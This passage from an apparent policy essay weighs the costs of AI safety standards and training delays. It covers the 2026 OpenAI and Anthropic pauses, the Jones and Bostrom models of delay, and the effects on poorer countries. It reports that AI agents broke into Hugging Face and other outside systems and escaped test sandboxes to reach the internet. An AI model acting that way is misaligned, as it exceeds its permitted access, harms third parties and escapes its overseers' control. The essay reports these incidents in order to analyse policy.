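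Countries that want to build frontier models themselves would still bear the cost of compliance. At that price, OpenEuroLLM's budget of about €37 million would barely cover two rounds. A group that pooled enough money to train a frontier model could pay, but it would also need staff who had prepared a model for such tests before, and most people with that experience work for the companies it would be competing with.

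## What slower progress would cost and who would pay

Companies and governments that can afford a standard's tests may still object to the delay. Its length depends on what the standard requires. Tests before release might take days or weeks, and a developer can do other work in the meantime. A failed test delays the release until the developer fixes the problem. A cap on training could add years, as it did in Gan's model of three competing companies.

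Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argues that pacing means giving laboratories "enough time" to meet reasonable safety bars rather than imposing a fixed delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Nobody can say in advance how long that will take, so the best evidence comes from cases in which developers stopped.

### What developers stopped in 2026

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI halted some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for succeeding at tasks. It described the halt in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and the restart in *Path to Astra* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that other research and work on customer products continued. A second pause in September lasted 11 days, according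 to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Anthropic, whose models had also entered outsiders' systems, described its pauses in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

| What stopped | For how long | What went on meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Other research and customer products |
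| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on frontier models and internal use of them | 11 days, until 1 October | Security tests by teams of AI agents |
| Anthropic's higher-risk training tasks for unreleased models | Several weeks, and longer for some | Work on the release of Fable 5.1 |
| All changes to Anthropic's training tasks | About a month from April | Testing and repair of existing tasks |

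*Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that neither company paused completely. Fable 5.1 had probably finished training some time earlier, so a halt in training did not delay it. Such a halt mostly delays the next model, and customers may never notice.

OpenAI spoke of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. It estimated that its new monitoring system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in the spring, and its product teams had stopped developing most new features.

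OpenAI's September pause improved safety somewhat. During it, the company's agents found unknown software flaws that let them escape their closed test environments and reach the internet, and the company repaired the flaws before it resumed training. But The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had not verified OpenAI's fixes for other weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. Nobody has quantified how much these repairs reduced the risk of catastrophe.

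It is also hard to tell whether rivals gained. The frontier score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, has recently risen by about 15 points a year. At that rate, a rival would have gained about 0.6 points on OpenAI if OpenAI had made no progress for two weeks, which is too small to distinguish from ordinary differences between models. But OpenAI did make progress, and Anthropic was slowing some of its own work at about the same time.

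These pauses are better evidence about short delays than long ones. A company that voluntarily stops for two weeks might still fight a rule that could stop it for two years. Each company chose when to stop and when it was safe to resume, and both had just had embarrassing accidents. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that Anthropic had once committed to pausing training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but rolled this back in February 2026.

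### When a delay is worth its cost

A delay is worth having if

Δp × L > B,

where Δp is the reduction in the chance of catastrophe, L is the loss that a catastrophe would cause, and B is the value of the benefits that people have to wait for. If a delay cuts the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, it pays as long as the postponed benefits are worth less than a hundredth of everything a catastrophe would destroy. The difficulty is in putting L and B in the same units.

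In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones compares the economic growth AI could bring with the risk of human extinction by measuring both in terms of people's consumption. Suppose that AI makes incomes grow by 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of extinction. Jones values a year of life at about six times what a person consumes in a year, so a 1% chance of losing it is equivalent to losing 6% of consumption. That is less than the 10% gain, so it makes sense to keep using AI.

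As people grow richer, they have more to lose, and extra income adds less to their lives. Society should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the 1% risk then cancels out the 10% gain. How soon that happens depends on how quickly the benefit of extra income shrinks. If each doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, society uses the AI for 40 years, by which time incomes are about 55 times higher but the accumulated chance of extinction is 33%. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, society stops after about four and a half years, with incomes 57% higher and an accumulated risk of about 4%.

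Jones's model is about when to stop, but its figures can also be used to estimate what a safety standard is worth. At today's incomes, halving the annual risk from 1% to 0.5% is worth as much as 3% of consumption. A standard that achieved this would be worth adopting if it cut annual growth from 10% to 8%, but not if it cut growth to 6%. If AI added only two percentage points to growth, even a 1% annual risk would not be worth taking.

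In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones approached the same question using the value US agencies place on preventing one death when they write safety rules, about $10 million. At that value, cutting a person's risk of death by one percentage point is worth $100,000, more than a year's economic output per American. Spread over 20 years, that would justify spending at least 5% of GDP annually, provided the spending removed the risk. Jones notes that during the COVID-19 pandemic the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

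By that measure, extra monitoring and a few weeks of testing are worthwhile if they noticeably reduce the risk. But spending money on safety is different from delaying progress. A country can pay for inspectors without postponing a cancer drug, whereas a cap on AI training might postpone it for everyone.

### The lives lost by waiting

About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal illness, because refusing the technology would also leave people to die. He considers only the interests of people now alive and assumes that a successful superintelligence could cure ageing. People would then die at the rate of healthy 20-year-olds and could expect to live another 1,400 years instead of 40. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would raise life expectancy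 as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97%, since 3% of 1,400 years is about 40 years.

The choice is usually about when to launch, though. In the simplest version of Bostrom's timing model, safety work steadily reduces the risk while people go on dying of other causes. The best delay in years is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)].

Here p is the risk if developers launched today, and r is the continuous rate at which safety work reduces it. The death rate is m₀ before the launch (1 in 40 a year) and m₁ afterwards (1 in 1,400). If the formula gives zero or less, people should not wait at all. It produces these delays:

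| Risk at the start | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |

Long delays make sense only when safety improves at a moderate rate. If it improves very slowly, people die of other causes during the wait while the risk from AI barely falls. If it improves very fast, a short wait is enough. Even at moderate rates, the population in Bostrom's model would accept a high risk. If the risk started at 50% and fell by a tenth each year, they would launch the AI once the risk reached about 19%, because from then on another month of waiting would lead to more deaths than it prevented.

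Bostrom also expects safety work to speed up once developers can probe the finished system directly. This favours moving quickly until that point and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In a version of the model with safety tests, the best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing. That is close to Toner's idea of pacing and to a standard with a pass mark, although Bostrom warns that sensible criteria could be hard to specify precisely enough.

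He lists many ways a pause could go wrong. An exemption for national security could push work into military laboratories. Chips and better training methods could accumulate during the pause and cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ended. A temporary ban could become permanent, or people could find an early pause pointless and refuse a later one that they needed. These dangers are greater for long, broad bans than for conditions on a particular release.

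Bostrom's method can also support a long delay. In Gan's model, the common rule on computing power delays launch by 51 months and cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 4.1%. If a catastrophe killed everyone, the average person's life expectancy on Bostrom's assumptions would be about 350 years with the earlier launch and about 1,200 with the later one, even though roughly one person in ten would die during the wait. The objection to delay is therefore much weaker when a rule greatly reduces the risk.

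### Which assumptions drive the disagreement

How much people would gain from superintelligence matters most if only people now alive count. If a 20% risk falls by a tenth each year, the formula gives a best delay of 8 months when superintelligence adds 1,360 years to people's lives, but nearly 11 years when it adds only 20. Valuing each future year 3% less than the one before would lengthen the 8 months to about 2.6 years, because the centuries people might gain would count for less. However, if life after the launch were also much better than life today, this discounting could favour launching sooner.

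Bostrom notes that Jones's planner would accept a much greater total risk if AI also reduced mortality. People can tire of a larger income much sooner than of staying alive. Someone who expects AI to bring faster growth but no cure for ageing should therefore be much more cautious than someone who expects both.

Counting future generations changes the answer more than any of these figures. Extinction would then prevent the lives of everyone who might ever have been born, while a delay would only postpone the benefits. Bostrom argued in a 2003 paper that very long delays could be justified on this view if they made extinction less likely. In the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says that he set this perspective aside and a full judgement would have to include it.

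Critics doubt that Bostrom's narrower view captures what even the people now alive care about. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objected that counting healthy years leaves out ordinary people's wish for their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that people also care about their ageing parents, which is a reason to move faster, and that a narrow view can be worth studying as part of a broader one. Others complained that he left out futures worse than death, such as one in which a few people use AI to dominate everyone else. They also asked why he did not give more weight to the chance that ordinary medicine, or AI short of superintelligence, would extend lives without the risks of superintelligence.

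In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström treats Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent. Bostrom denies that his analysis supports any particular policy by itself. Both sides' conclusions depend on estimates that nobody can yet check, especially how dangerous a launch would be and how quickly waiting would make it safer. A standard that required developers to measure their progress on safety could at least provide better evidence of how quickly waiting reduces the danger.

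### Who would bear the delay

Frontier developers and their investors would pay first, through idle chips, extra monitoring and delayed sales. Their customers would be affected next, and most people who use the newest models at work live in rich countries. OpenAI warned that Astra's safety checks would sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including cyber defence. A hospital's security team could lose time this way even after a model had passed its tests.

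Bostrom argues that the poor, the old and the sick should generally want superintelligence sooner than comfortable people do, because they have less to lose and more to gain. Although populations in poor countries are younger, people there die earlier and on average have fewer years left than people in rich countries. Giving extra weight to the worst off, as many welfare measures do, shortens the best delay.

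This assumes that the benefits reach poor people soon after the launch. Bostrom leaves aside whether citizens of the leading country would gain more than others, and that may matter more for Kenya than the launch date. Combination treatment for HIV became standard in rich countries in 1996. Seven years later, about 100,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa were receiving it, roughly 2% of those who needed it. An AI-designed drug that spread as slowly would reach most Kenyan patients many years late, whether or not its developer had spent an extra month on safety tests.

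Forecasts also suggest that AI's economic gains will be uneven. *The Global Impact of AI* (2025), an IMF working paper by Eugenio Cerutti and colleagues, estimates that AI could add more than twice as much to growth in advanced economies as in low-income countries. Better preparation and access would reduce the difference but probably not remove it. The World Trade Organization's *World Trade Report 2025* describes a more hopeful case, in which poorer countries halve the digital infrastructure gap with rich ones and use AI more widely. AI would then raise incomes by about 15% in low-income economies and 14% in middle-income ones by 2040.

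If the 15% built up evenly over 15 years, delaying all of it by a year would leave low-income countries about 1% poorer in 2040 than without the delay, and a two-week delay would leave them about 0.04% poorer. A percentage point of income matters more to a family that struggles to buy food, so a long delay could do real harm in these countries even if rich countries lost more money.

A rule that delays frontier models would not necessarily delay these gains by as much, however. A clinic could still adopt last year's model, and a country short of electricity or trained staff cannot make much use of the newest models. Such a country could use the extra time to train teachers, adapt models to its languages and build its own testing unit before more powerful systems arrive, but it would need money to do so. Without that investment, a year's delay would leave it no better prepared and would postpone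 any benefits by a year.

A poor country therefore has most to fear from a long delay to medicine it would actually have received. It would gain most if the delay were short and came with help. It would also benefit from any reduction in the risk of catastrophe, which it shares with everyone else, even if it never got a frontier model of its own.

### Whether a slower frontier would narrow the gap

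Supporters of restraint sometimes suggest that slowing the leaders would let others catch up. Open-weight models lag the frontier by four months, which is about 5 points on Epoch's index at a pace of about 15 points a year. Suppose a standard halved the frontier's pace to 7.5 points a year while the followers kept moving at 15. The gap would shrink by 7.5 points a year and close in eight months. This illustration uses invented speeds and assumes that a point on the index is equally hard to gain at every level.

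The followers would probably slow down too, because they learn from the leaders' published methods, train on the outputs of the leaders' models and hire people who have worked on those models. They would also have less to learn as they got closer, as in Gan's model of a mutual pause. If half of their progress depended on the leaders' speed, halving that speed would slow the followers to 11.25 points a year, and the gap would take 16 months to close. The gap might never close if the standard also applied to the followers, or if they could not get enough chips.

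Most of these followers are companies in countries that already have strong AI industries, especially China. American supporters of restraint worry about the same arithmetic. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that Amodei thinks Chinese projects could move ahead if American companies slowed by more than their lead. With the invented speeds, a four-month lead would be gone after eight months at half speed. A slowdown that narrowed the gap could therefore also make restraint depend much more on trust, as it does in the race models when rivals are near parity.

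For many everyday uses, the gap may already matter less than the index suggests. Kumari cites figures from the measurement company Larridin, first reported by Fortune, showing that several Chinese models could handle about 75% of the engineering tasks Larridin tracked, at around a fifth of the cost of American models. The American models kept their advantage on the most complex tasks. A small business in Nairobi that needs help with routine software would gain little from slower progress at the frontier, because a cheap model can already do much of the work.

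A smaller gap would not make anyone's tools better either. In the eight-month example, the followers are where they would have been without the standard, and the gap narrows only because the leaders have advanced less. That could help a Kenyan bank whose attackers would otherwise have had stronger models than its defenders. But a Kenyan hospital that uses a follower's model to read X-rays would have the same model it would have had without the standard, and a worse one if the followers also slowed down.
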